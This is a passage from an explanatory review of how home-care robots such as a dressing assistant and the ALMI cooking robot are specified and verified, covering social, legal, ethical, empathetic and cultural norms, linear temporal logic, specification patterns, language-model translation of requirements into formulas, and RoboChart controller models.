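# Specifying trustworthy robot behaviour, and the neglect of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns

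## What a behavioural specification for a robot is, and why it is hard to write

A behavioural specification is a precise statement of what a robot must do, may do and must not do. Engineers build the robot's software from it and check the finished software against it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses the definition in an international software engineering standard, "a definitive description of a system for the purpose of developing or validating" it. Writing a specification is manageable for a factory machine, because the owner controls nearly everything around it, but much harder for a robot that works in somebody's kitchen or bedroom.

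Researchers at the University of York and their partners have worked through the problem on two home robots. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a dressing assistant, still under development, that helps people get dressed at home. Its cameras track the person's posture and limbs. It can speak, recognise speech, open and close the curtains, and call human support staff by voice or video.

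ALMI is a wheeled, one-armed home-care robot that helps a person with mild motor and cognitive impairments to cook. According to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page, it gives spoken instructions step by step, fetches ingredients and utensils, and has to cope with interruptions such as a phone call or a power cut. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) adds that it must call emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or the smoke alarm goes off.

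### Requirement, specification, model and program

In everyday speech, "requirement" and "specification" mean nearly the same thing. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, distinguished them using the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo's requirement is that nobody enters without paying. This is a statement about the world, and the turnstile's computer can't observe all of it, because no sensor detects that a visitor has got inside. The computer receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can send signals that lock or unlock the barrier. A specification describes the machine's behaviour using only signals like these, which the machine can sense or control. It may constrain only what the machine controls, and its conditions may refer only to what has already happened.

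Deriving a specification from a requirement depends on facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, which *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) calls domain properties. Visitors to the zoo must push the barrier before they can enter, and they cannot push it while it is locked. A computer can therefore keep entries from exceeding payments without sensing any entries, by counting coins and pushes and locking the barrier whenever the two counts are equal. The same reasoning works for the dressing assistant. Suppose the requirement is that nobody in the street sees the user undressed. The robot cannot sense every passer-by, but closed curtains block the view, so the specification can be that the curtains are closed before undressing begins.

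If a domain property is false, the machine can meet its specification and still fail. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens with a password. It works in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves, but fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them.

The program is the code that runs on the robot. A model is a simplified mathematical description of the robot's controller, often together with its surroundings, which engineers can analyse before the code exists. Roboticists also use "specification" in a wider sense than Jackson and Zave. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) call a task written in ordinary or structured language a mission requirement, and the same task written in a logic with exact meaning a mission specification. By this definition, "the robot eventually reaches the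 kitchen" becomes a specification once someone writes it in the logic, although it concerns the future and Jackson and Zave would still call it a requirement.

### What "trustworthy" adds

Functional requirements concern what the robot does, such as handing over the pasta or guiding an arm into a sleeve. Non-functional requirements concern how well it does this and within what limits, and usually cover dependability, performance and security. A robot can meet every functional requirement and still be unfit for use in a home.

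Abeywickrama and colleagues call an autonomous system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones. They distinguish this from trust, which belongs to the relationship between people and the machine and can decline even while the machine is operating safely. The literature review *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) identified eight qualities that make up trustworthiness: functionality (getting the task done), reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability and being ethical.

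Trustworthiness also requires evidence. A family has little reason to leave a robot alone with a frail relative just because it has behaved well so far. Someone has to show in advance that its behaviour will stay acceptable. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that every technique for showing this, from testing to mathematical proof, starts from a specification. These techniques therefore don't examine behaviour that the specification leaves out.

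Much of what engineers might leave out of a specification for a robot among people is social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC). Townsend and colleagues thought that earlier work on robot specifications had included few of these concerns. They treat them as non-functional requirements, alongside others such as security, and explain the five categories by showing how each applies to one norm, dignity, in the care of adults.

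| Category | What dignity asks for in adult care | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Respect for the person's personal and social identity | Use the person's preferred title, such as Dr or Rabbi |
| Legal | Treatment that ensures privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community, as English care regulations require | Keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the person permits disclosure |
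| Ethical | The person's own choice of care and support | Let people do what they prefer to do themselves, such as making their own tea |
| Empathetic | Compassion, and meaningful activities that use the person's skills | Arrange the home for ease of movement, for example by leaving doors open |
| Cultural | Help in keeping to a religiously mandated way of life | Include help with religious vestments in the care routine |

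Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave the boundaries between the categories loose. Cultural norms could be classed as social ones, and several rows of the table could swap categories without much harm. Privacy belongs to at least four categories, with different consequences in each. A breach may cause social embarrassment and lead to a civil action. The categories are useful mainly as a checklist, because a team that consults only its lawyers will miss non-legal concerns such as those about vestments.

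"Empathetic" is the label most open to misunderstanding, because Townsend and colleagues treat empathy as a capacity of the people who design and program the robot. Those people need it to see where the robot's behaviour would help or hurt someone. Townsend and colleagues regard the robot itself as devoid of empathy in any real sense, and they do not propose to build one that feels. Its designers instead program it to behave in ways that people recognise as considerate, though a norm of transparency may rule out a robot that mimics caring about its user.

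### Traces, temporal logic and model checking

To check a robot's behaviour mathematically, engineers usually represent it as a trace, a sequence of states in which each state is the set of facts true at that moment. Part of a trace for ALMI might be that it is in the kitchen, then in the kitchen and holding a plate, then in the living room and holding a plate. By convention the sequence is infinite, so a robot that has stopped for good repeats its last state for ever.

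Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about traces. To the "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" of ordinary logic it adds four operators for time, to which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, give plain-English readings close to these:

| Operator | Letter | True of a trace when | Household example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G | p holds in every state | The robot always stays out of the bathroom |
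| Eventually | F | p holds in at least one state | The robot eventually returns to its charger |
| Next | X | p holds in the next state | In the next state, the arm is still |
| Until | U | q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that | The curtains stay closed until the user is dressed |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define "eventually" and "always". "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means "not eventually not p". Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, mention the two broad kinds of property that engineers write this way, safety and liveness. A safety property is that something bad never happens, such as the robot entering the bathroom. A liveness property is that something good eventually happens, such as the robot returning to its charger. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot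 that calls for help a week after a fall satisfies "eventually the robot calls for help". Care robots therefore also need timed languages.

Model checking automatically examines every trace that a model can produce to see whether a given property holds in all of them. If the property fails in any, the tool returns a trace in which it fails, called a counterexample. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this, in a timed language, with a design for ALMI in which the engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The robot is required to call for support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. In the counterexample, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, three minutes pass before the robot stops fetching them, and two more pass before it makes the call. A tester might not have staged a fall at exactly that point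 for months.

Easterbrook distinguishes verification, which is checking that the solution meets the problem as written down, from validation, which is checking that the written problem is the right one and includes all the relevant requirements and domain properties. Model checking is a form of verification. It can prove that a model of the password-protected door meets its specification, but that proof will not keep strangers out of the care home.

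### Sources of difficulty

Ordinary language is ambiguous in ways people rarely notice, because they fill the gaps from experience. Menghi and colleagues give the example of an instruction to visit the kitchen and the office, which may mean both rooms in any order or the kitchen first. Traffic law contains many similar ambiguities. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who has begun overtaking should return to the left-hand side as soon as possible without cutting in. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that driving lessons consist largely of teaching learners how to interpret such phrases.

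A formula has only one meaning, but it may not be the one its writer intended. Menghi and colleagues imagine an expert who wants a robot to visit the kitchen before the office and writes F(kitchen ∧ F office), where F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". This formula requires the robot to be in the kitchen eventually, and from then to be in the office eventually. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies it, although it visited the office first. The writer has to add (¬office) U kitchen, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so that the robot stays out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. Menghi and colleagues offer a catalogue of templates, called specification patterns, so that engineers don't have to work out such corrections themselves.

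Greenman and colleagues began their study of these errors after a roboticist made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL at a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, did not correct it. When they asked people to translate English sentences into LTL, 47% of students' answers and 28% of answers from researchers who had met LTL before were wrong. They had chosen questions that people had already got wrong, and the researchers gave only 58 answers between them, so these figures don't show the error rate in routine work. The most common error was to leave out "always". Without it, "if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls for help" applies only to the first state of the trace. The formula for keeping the curtains closed until the user is dressed is false if the user never finishes dressing, even if the curtains stay closed throughout, and it does not require anyone to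 open them afterwards. Many respondents got at least one of these points about "until" wrong.

Review by a second person is not a reliable safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formulas in a related logic would keep a simulated agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture-the-flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average, and they leaned towards approval, so faulty formulas could get through. Language models have since made formulas easier to write. Newcomb and Ochoa had six of them, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 loosely worded requirements into LTL, five times each, and judged the results good enough for practical use without special training. Models have improved since. But whoever asked for the formula must still judge whether it matches what they meant, and Newcomb and Ochoa regard that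 as a real obstacle for anyone without training in logic. To help, they had the models explain which phrase became which part of the formula, and they suggest drawing formulas as timelines.

A specification also has to include assumptions about the robot's surroundings. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that tries to construct a controller from that requirement alone reports that none can exist, because the requirement doesn't rule out walls that move and hit the robot. Someone has to add that walls don't move. No engineer would think to mention this to a human worker, and it is hard to know how many other such assumptions are missing. The problem is worse with people, because no assumption about them is as safe. They step into the robot's path, change their minds or refuse help, and somebody will eventually violate any assumption strong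 enough to make the problem tractable.

A robot cannot sense some of the facts that matter most. To respect the user's autonomy, an early version of ALMI's rules forbade the robot to call emergency support after a fall unless the user assented. Calinescu and colleagues found that this rule would stop the robot from ever calling for help for an unconscious user, who needed it most but could not assent. Rewording the rule was not enough to fix this, because the robot could not distinguish a refusal from silence. It needed a new capability, which was to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the user replied.

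This kind of model checking needs a finite model, but a home is not finite in any useful sense. Stefanakos (2026), in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*, describes how ALMI's planner reduces the home to a graph of a handful of locations and the paths between them. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through. If someone has moved a chair or is standing where the model did not predict, the graph is wrong, even if the calculations on it are exact. The team therefore left collision prevention to the onboard sensors and used predictions of human movement mainly for efficiency. In tests, a real robot kept operating safely when people did not behave as the model predicted. Time needs simplifying too. Calinescu and colleagues note that one model has to cover both the robot's control cycle, which lasts a fraction of a second, and the user's consent,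 which may need renewing after days or weeks.

Finally, requirements that are each reasonable can conflict. The dressing assistant should obey its user and protect the user's privacy, but these requirements conflict if the user, half dressed, tells it to open the curtains. ALMI's early rules had a conflict that is harder to spot. If the user refused help after a fall, the robot must not call emergency support for four minutes, but after a smoke alarm it had to call within two. If the alarm sounded shortly after the refusal, the robot could not follow both rules. Townsend and colleagues deal with such conflicts by adding "unless" clauses to the rules. Logic can help people find the conflicts, but they must use judgement to decide which consideration should give way. Some conflicts cannot be fully resolved. For example, Abeywickrama and colleagues mention definitions of fairness that no system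 could satisfy all at once.

The importance of each difficulty depends on the kind of machine. The survey by Abeywickrama and colleagues came out of a 2021 workshop of British researchers, so it records informed opinion rather than measurement, but the contrasts it draws are plausible. For self-driving cars, the main obstacles are the lack of machine-readable traffic rules and the need to specify what other road users will do. For drones that learn from experience, the main obstacle is specifying what should happen in conditions their training didn't cover. Engineers can specify each robot in a swarm in the conventional way, but the behaviour that matters emerges from the interaction of all the robots. Emergency response involves many machines and people acting at once under time pressure, and Abeywickrama and colleagues explicitly ask for SLEEC requirements there from the design stage on.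 The two home robots belong with the systems that assist a single person, where the hardest thing to specify is the person. Such a robot has to infer what its user believes and intends from sparse, noisy sensor data, and the user changes. Someone recovering from an operation, for example, may need a different amount of help each week.

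## Turning a mission stated in words into logical formulas

Missions about where a robot should go are among the easiest to specify, because a robot can usually determine which room it is in, but mistakes are still possible. If the robot may visit the kitchen and the office in either order, the formula is F kitchen ∧ F office, where F means "eventually". If it must visit the kitchen first, F(kitchen ∧ F office) is not enough, because the robot could still enter the office before the kitchen, as long as it returned to the office later. Menghi and colleagues therefore add (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

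The corrected formula still lets the robot return to the kitchen before it moves on to the office, and an engineer who wants to forbid this must add another condition. Menghi and colleagues treat the possible readings as separate patterns. The table shows which traces four of these patterns allow, assuming the robot goes to its charger after the last room listed and stays there.

| Rooms in order | Visit | Sequenced Visit | Ordered Visit | Strict Ordered Visit |
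|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitchen, hall, kitchen, office | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Office, kitchen, office | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Office, kitchen | Yes | No | No | No |

### The 22 patterns

To spare engineers from working out such conditions each time, Menghi and colleagues collected missions that roboticists had already described. They drew 245 requirements about movement from 306 papers published between 2013 and 2017 in two robotics journals and two conferences. They found none in three leading software engineering conferences. Two of the researchers divided the requirements between them and labelled each one with the specification problems it posed. For example, a requirement for a robot to patrol a site and read valves and gauges at four checkpoints received the labels "patrol" and "instantaneous reaction". The team then merged labels that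 posed the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", dropped those that concerned only an action, such as "balance", and arranged the rest in a tree.

The finished tree has 22 patterns, some of which the team added while evaluating the catalogue. Each entry gives the pattern's purpose, known uses, variations and related patterns, with a template in LTL and another in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also express that something happens in at least one possible future. Ten core movement patterns are for reaching places, once or repeatedly. Six avoidance patterns limit where the robot may go, when, or how often. Six trigger patterns tie the robot's behaviour to an event or make it wait for one. In the formulas below, → means "if … then".

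| Pattern | Group | Household example | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Visit | Core movement | Visit the kitchen, then the office | F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ ((¬office) U kitchen) |
| Patrolling | Core movement | Keep checking the kitchen and the hall | G F kitchen ∧ G F hall |
| Global Avoidance | Avoidance | Never enter the bathroom | G ¬bathroom |
| Past Avoidance | Avoidance | Stay out of the bedroom until invited | (¬bedroom) U invited |
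| Delayed Reaction | Trigger | After an alarm, call for help at some point | G(alarm → F call) |

In Patrolling, G F means that at every moment another visit lies ahead, so the robot never stops returning. Delayed Reaction has stricter variants. Instantaneous Reaction, G(alarm → call), requires the call in the same state as the alarm, and Prompt Reaction, G(alarm → X call), requires it in the next state. Bound Reaction replaces → with ↔ ("if and only if"), which also forbids the call at any other time.

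A template can impose a requirement that its user did not intend. The Past Avoidance formula uses the ordinary "until", which requires the invitation to come eventually, so a robot that is never invited and never enters the bedroom violates the formula. Logicians also have a weak "until", usually written W, which does not require the second condition ever to come true. Menghi and colleagues use W in their patterns for visiting places equally often, but not in Past Avoidance.

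Templates also depend on what counts as one state. Strict Ordered Patrolling makes a robot alternate between, say, the kitchen and the hall, and forbids a second state in the kitchen before the next state in the hall. If the robot's software records a state every second, staying in the kitchen for two seconds breaks the rule. Menghi and colleagues therefore list a variation that allows consecutive states in the same place. The catalogue's patterns describe locations, conditions and actions, and none deals specifically with what a robot owes people, such as privacy.

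### From structured English to a moving robot

Menghi and colleagues built a tool, PsALM (Pattern bAsed Mission specifier), that fills in the templates for engineers. The user writes a mission in a restricted form of English by joining patterns with AND and OR. One component identifies the patterns in the sentence, and two others translate them into LTL and CTL. For the example above, the user would choose Ordered Visit and name the kitchen and the office, and the tool would generate both halves of the formula.

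A planner can then look for a sequence of moves that satisfies the LTL formula, and a simulator or real robot can carry out the plan. PsALM can also prepare the formula for NuSMV, a model checker, or Spectra, an environment for developing robot software.

Menghi and colleagues tested this approach on five scenarios that they defined with Bosch and PAL Robotics. A supermarket robot checked four places for missing goods and helped people restock water. Three hospital robots fetched supplies and kept watch on restricted areas. In the other scenarios, robots delivered coffee in a university, looked for intruders in a shop at night, and told employees to leave during a fire. Each scenario needed two to four patterns. PsALM generated all the specifications without human help, and real robots carried out the resulting plans. The tests showed that the whole process works for missions that the researchers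 had helped to devise.

### How much the patterns cover

A harder test used 436 requirements that other people had written in ordinary language, 428 of them for 11 robot applications in Spectra. Two of the researchers independently tried to express each requirement in patterns. At least one of them judged 66 requirements inexpressible, 47 of them from a single application, and at least one found another 102 ambiguous. Neither saw any ambiguity in the remaining 268, yet they chose the same patterns for only 112 of these (42%).

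Menghi and colleagues concluded that the catalogue reduces ambiguity because each combination of patterns has one exact meaning, which is true once someone has chosen a combination. But these two people knew the catalogue better than any customer would, and they usually read a sentence differently without noticing that it was ambiguous. The figure may exaggerate their disagreement, since different patterns can sometimes describe the same behaviour. Even so, choosing a pattern does not show that it matches what the requirement's writer meant.

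The team also checked how many existing formulas the patterns could produce, and reported 1,154 out of 1,251, or 92%. The same Spectra applications supplied 1,216 of the 1,251 formulas, and only 424 of those 1,216 (35%) matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns at first. Another 127 only described the starting state and contained no temporal operator, and the team counted these as covered. A further 442 matched variants of the trigger patterns that the team then added to the catalogue. Another 129, which used operators for the past, matched after the team rewrote them. Because this data helped to shape the catalogue, the 92% is not the result of a test on fresh data.

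Even the initial matches varied little, as 318 of the 424 were instances of Instantaneous Reaction. Menghi and colleagues explain that Spectra accepts only a limited part of LTL, in which most rules relate the current state to the next. The other 35 formulas came from a 2018 paper by Ruchkin and colleagues, and all but two of them fitted the patterns. This test was fresher but small, and most of these formulas were instances of Strict Ordered Visit.

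To test whether the templates themselves were correct, the team generated 12 random buildings, each a four-by-four grid with four impassable cells. They also created ten missions, each combining one movement, one avoidance and one trigger pattern. For each mission and building, they gave the model checker NuSMV the negated formula, which holds only if no route fulfils the mission. Any counterexample NuSMV found was therefore a route that did, so it could serve as a planner. It found a route in 25 of the 120 cases, and simulation confirmed that these routes were correct. In the other 95, the researchers had expected no route to exist. The LTL and CTL versions also gave matching results whenever the team compared them.

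These tests would reveal an error in a template if it led to a route the researchers did not expect. They could not show whether an engineer outside the team would choose the right template, and the researchers left user studies for later.

### Controlled English and later catalogues

An engineer who writes LTL by hand can use everything the logic can express, but the error rates that Greenman and colleagues found make this a risky default. Another option is a controlled language, which looks like English but gives each sentence one fixed meaning. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses one called FRETISH. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, describe its sentences as a series of fields: the mode in which the rule applies, a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a probability, a timing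 and a response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. A rule for a home robot might read "In Cooking whenever smokeAlarm Robot shall eventually satisfy callSupport", and FRET would generate the formula.

Users of FRETISH must decide things that ordinary English leaves vague. A condition that begins with "upon" calls for a response when it becomes true, while one that begins with "whenever" calls for a response at every moment it is true. If a robot should ask "Are you okay?" when its user falls, "upon" makes it ask once per fall, but "whenever" with an immediate response makes it ask continually while the user is on the floor. Etumi and colleagues found that this choice made them more precise, and they changed one of their own patterns from "whenever" to "upon" after discussing it with experts. FRET also uses the weak "until", so a robot required to wait outside the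 bedroom until it is invited in still meets the requirement if the invitation never comes.

The drawback is that engineers must learn the language. Newcomb and Ochoa point out that they must also understand its assumptions and the cases in which a sentence doesn't fit its template.

Etumi and colleagues used FRET to test how well the robot patterns suit space missions, providing the fresh data that the 2019 evaluation lacked. Vázquez, Mavridou and others had already translated the patterns into FRETISH and extended the catalogue to 28 patterns. Etumi and colleagues took 116 requirements from 14 publications on systems such as NASA's Perseverance rover and the Astrobee robots on the International Space Station. Existing patterns fitted 41 of these (35%) unchanged, the same share as in the first pass over the Spectra formulas. Variants of existing patterns fitted another 52. Most kinds of variant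 tied a pattern to an operating mode, such as a spacecraft's safe mode.

Spacecraft and the Spectra robots have little in common, so the matching percentages may be a coincidence. But both results suggest that about a third of a new project's requirements will fit a pattern directly, and that someone who understands the logic will need to adapt most of the others.

Five new patterns accounted for 18 more requirements. They cover moving through phases of a mission, transmitting data, reconnecting after a lost signal, staying within a perimeter and keeping out of a zone. Five experts, including some from NASA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, recognised all of these from their own work, but almost all noted the lack of patterns for handling errors and recovering from failures. Several observed that the patterns included no assumptions about unpredictable surroundings. Several also said that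 a robot might acceptably enter a forbidden zone if it left soon enough, a limit that plain LTL cannot express in units of time.

The same limit applies to a home robot that has four minutes to call for help. Patterns for quantities do exist. Konrad and Cheng published some for real-time software in 2005, Grunske published some for probabilities in 2008, and Menghi and others added a catalogue of quantitative patterns for mobile robots in 2022. FRET has a field for probability, so a user can require a robot to reach a safe area with a probability of at least 0.99. How well it handles time is less clear. Newcomb and Ochoa describe its output as metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators, but Etumi and colleagues found that FRET couldn't express the real-time variants their experts wanted.

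### Language models as translators

A language model can start from whatever the user types, without a catalogue or a controlled language. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often the resulting formula is right. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divided the translation into steps and tested each one. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) tested an existing translator, Lang2LTL, on robot tasks. Newcomb and Ochoa used requirements from real software documents. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) compared small translators that run on the robot with two large recent models.

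| Study | What the system had to translate | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | Sentences with placeholders for places and actions | 100% (best system) |
| English and colleagues | The same sentences in full | 46–60% (best system) |
| *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities* | Generic robot tasks | About 88% at most without retraining |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements, first attempt | 63–83%, depending on the model |
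| Schön and colleagues | Instructions to visit places and move objects | 91% (Claude Opus 5.5), 89% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Schön and colleagues | Sentences with nested temporal conditions | 74%, 73% |
| Schön and colleagues | Commands to a mine rover | 97%, 96% |

The difference between the first two rows comes from a step called grounding, in which the system matches the user's words to the names the robot uses. For example, one instruction told a warehouse robot to "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage", and the correct formula had to refer to the item wine_glass. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, because English and colleagues used grounding models that were small or old even then (the newest was GPT-4.1 mini), and the task involved 80 kinds of object under varied names. Lang2LTL had a different weakness, in that many of its formulas were wrong even when it had identified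 the places and objects correctly.

Newcomb and Ochoa examined 450 formulas. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a basic statement badly (29). Another 23 formulas could remain true while the system violated the requirement. One requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, and the models got it right only 17% of the time. They tended to write that override is permitted if neither condition holds, which leaves out what happens when one of them does.

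The same mistake is easy to make with household rules. Suppose the curtains may be open except while the user is undressing. The formula G(¬undressing → open) forces them open whenever the user is not undressing and doesn't restrict them when the user is. The correct formula is G(undressing → ¬open). The models did almost as badly, at 27%, on a rule that whoever started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Many formulas covered just one of the two roles. The models handled complicated sentences with an explicit "if" and "until" better than these short ones about permissions and roles, and rules for living alongside people are often permissions.

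Schön and colleagues built a translator that answers a fixed set of questions about an instruction, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter and, if so, which. It puts the answers into templates instead of generating text, and many of the templates correspond to the patterns of Menghi and colleagues. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it takes about a second per instruction. It was right for 80% of the ordinary instructions and 95% of the mine-rover commands. A second version, for nested conditions, builds the formula one level at a time and was right for 66% of the nested sentences.

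They designed the questions for the ordinary instructions after looking at the correct formulas, much as Menghi and colleagues had extended their catalogue. But the accuracy was nearly the same, at 79%, on 452 instructions they had not used in the design.

Both English et al. and Schön et al. counted a translation as correct only if it was equivalent to a single reference formula, and Schön et al. also ruled out asking the user what an instruction meant. Newcomb and Ochoa allowed several correct translations of one requirement, but they still judged by hand which ones captured its meaning. When two experts can read the same sentence differently without noticing, a high score shows that the translator usually finds a reading the researchers accept, but a particular user may have meant something else.

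### Noticing a wrong formula

The pattern-based translator produces only well-formed formulas, and F(kitchen ∧ F office) is also well formed, so a syntax check will not find the error in either case. It is more useful to write down a few traces, decide which ones the robot should be allowed to follow, and check whether the formula accepts those and rejects the others.

Checking a formula requires both acceptable and unacceptable traces. English and colleagues supply one of each with every sentence in their benchmark. On the search-and-rescue sentences, 75% of the best system's formulas were true of the acceptable trace and 79% were false of the unacceptable one, but only 54% passed both tests. The same share were correct. Someone who tried only the acceptable trace would have approved many wrong formulas.

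People also seem to judge traces better than they write formulas. When Greenman and colleagues asked whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, students in one class made errors in 64 of 513 answers (12%) and researchers in 4 of 116 (3%), compared with 47% and 28% for writing formulas. The comparison is rough because the questions were not matched for difficulty. Most of the students' errors on traces involved "until".

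The most revealing traces are usually those in which an event never happens, two things happen at once, or the condition already holds in the first state. Specialists get these wrong too. Greenman and colleagues state that no trace can satisfy G(red) U (¬red), a common wrong answer about a red light. Any trace that starts with the light off satisfies it, because the first part of an "until" formula need not hold if the second part is true immediately.

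Etumi and colleagues' pattern for keeping a robot out of a zone, G(moving → ¬zone), is less strict than the older Future Avoidance pattern, G(moving → G ¬zone), though they describe it as stricter. They reason that the older pattern lets the robot be in the zone at the moment it moves, but G means "always", which includes the present. A robot that moves, stops and is then carried into the zone violates the older pattern but not the new one.

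The 2019 catalogue has a similar flaw. Its Sequenced Patrolling pattern is meant to make a robot keep visiting places in sequence, and for three rooms the formula is G F(kitchen ∧ F(hall ∧ F study)). This formula is equivalent to ordinary Patrolling, which imposes no order. A robot that keeps visiting the rooms in reverse, from the study to the hall to the kitchen, satisfies the formula because after each visit to the kitchen it reaches the hall on the next lap and the study on the lap after that. An engineer who cares about the order needs Ordered Patrolling.

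Software can do part of this work. Menghi and colleagues used a program called Spot to turn each pattern into a diagram of the traces it allows, then inspected the diagrams by hand. Schön and colleagues used Spot to check whether two formulas were equivalent. If two translations of an instruction are not equivalent, some trace satisfies one and violates the other. An engineer can describe that trace to the person who will live with the robot, who can then say, without knowing any logic, whether going to the office before the kitchen would matter. Comparing formulas cannot reveal a requirement that both omit.

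## Modelling the robot's controller so that its behaviour can be checked

To check a formula before building the robot, engineers also need a model of the controller, the software that determines how the robot reacts to its sensors. Roboticists usually sketch a controller as a state machine, a diagram with a box for each activity, such as searching or charging, and arrows for the events that switch the robot from one activity to another. Li, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017), in *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers*, observe that engineers typically draw these diagrams ad hoc, with no formal meaning, and then write code only weakly connected to them.

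RoboChart, a diagram language from the University of York, uses boxes and arrows but gives every element a mathematical meaning, so that a program can examine every behaviour the diagram permits. The *RoboChart Reference Manual* (Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2016) describes the notation, and the journal article *RoboChart* (Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account of the mathematics, including the treatment of time.

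### Why an ordinary diagram is not enough

The journal article starts from another team's published diagram of a foraging robot, which collects an object, carries it a set distance towards a nest, then stops and waits to hand it to another robot. The diagram did not show which state the robot starts in or how long it waits before giving up, so two programmers could have built different robots from it. Miyazawa and colleagues had to use the accompanying English description to work out a precise version with explicit time limits for waiting and exploring.

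Their analysis also exposed an ambiguity that is hard to see in the drawing. Suppose the robot has passed the set distance but has also just reached the nest and stored its object. One arrow sends it back for another object, and a second makes it wait to hand over an object it no longer has. Both apply, and the original diagram gave neither priority. Engineers call this nondeterminism. A designer may want to leave a choice open, but here a programmer would have had to guess which arrow to follow.

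### The parts of a RoboChart model

A RoboChart model begins with a robotic platform, which lists what the software may assume about the hardware. The list can include variables, such as the distance travelled; operations, such as moving at a given speed; and events, which are instantaneous interactions between the robot and its surroundings. A real robot detects an obstacle by reading a sensor and analysing the result, but the model reduces this to one event, "obstacle", which occurs only when an obstacle is present.

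In RoboChart, a controller contains one or more state machines, and a module connects the controllers to the platform. Each state can have one action that the robot performs when it enters the state, another that continues while it stays there, and a third that it performs when it leaves. An arrow between states represents a transition, which can have an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and an action to perform on the way. RoboChart is based on UML, the standard family of software diagrams, but leaves out some of its features. For example, a machine cannot be in two parallel states at once, because this would complicate the mathematics and it is unclear from the robotics literature how such states should interact.

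### The chemical detector

The manual's main example is a wheeled robot that looks for the source of a chemical and marks it with a flag. Its platform has wall sensors on the left and right, a sensor that reports the position of a chemical source, a light, and operations for moving, loading a flag and releasing it. The main state machine works as follows:

1. The robot enters a state called Detect and, inside it, a smaller state called Searching. It sets a variable, "reached", to false and begins a random walk.
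2. The chemical sensor raises an alarm that carries the position of the source. The machine stores the position and moves to the state Approach, where it calls the operation that drives the robot there.
3. When the drive ends, the machine sets "reached" to true. This satisfies the condition on the arrow from Detect to the state Flag.
4. On entering Flag, the robot loads a flag and releases it beside the source.
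5. The machine returns to Detect, sets "reached" to false again and resumes the random walk.

A second controller waits for a signal from the first and then switches the light on and off, changing every five seconds.

The random walk has its own state machine, in which the robot learns from collisions. The robot may have a wall on its left, its right, both sides or neither, and in each situation it can go forwards, reverse, turn left or turn right. Each action starts with a probability of one quarter. The robot becomes more likely to repeat an action in the same situation if it does not hit anything, and less likely if it does. When Miyazawa and colleagues checked the main machine, they replaced the entire walk with a single event. This kept the model small, but their results cover the order of searching, approaching and flagging, and not whether the robot avoids walls.

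### Adding time

Unless an engineer specifies otherwise, operations in RoboChart take no time. The instruction wait(10) sets aside ten time units for an activity. A deadline requires an action to finish, or an event to occur, within a given time. A clock lets the machine measure how long ago something happened, so that an arrow can depend on the elapsed time.

A version of the detector in the manual uses all of these. The robot charges its battery for 10 units, then resets a clock and starts searching. If more than 10 units pass without an alarm, it stops searching and tries to return to its base. Once it reaches a chemical source, it must finish dropping the flag within 5 units. A robot that begins charging at time 0 starts searching at time 10 and, without an alarm, gives up just after time 20. If it reaches a source at time 18, the flag must be down by time 23.

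The wait is an estimate, built into the software, of how long charging takes, whereas the deadline is a requirement on the hardware. Drawing the deadline in the diagram does not make the flag mechanism any faster.

### From the diagram to a CSP process

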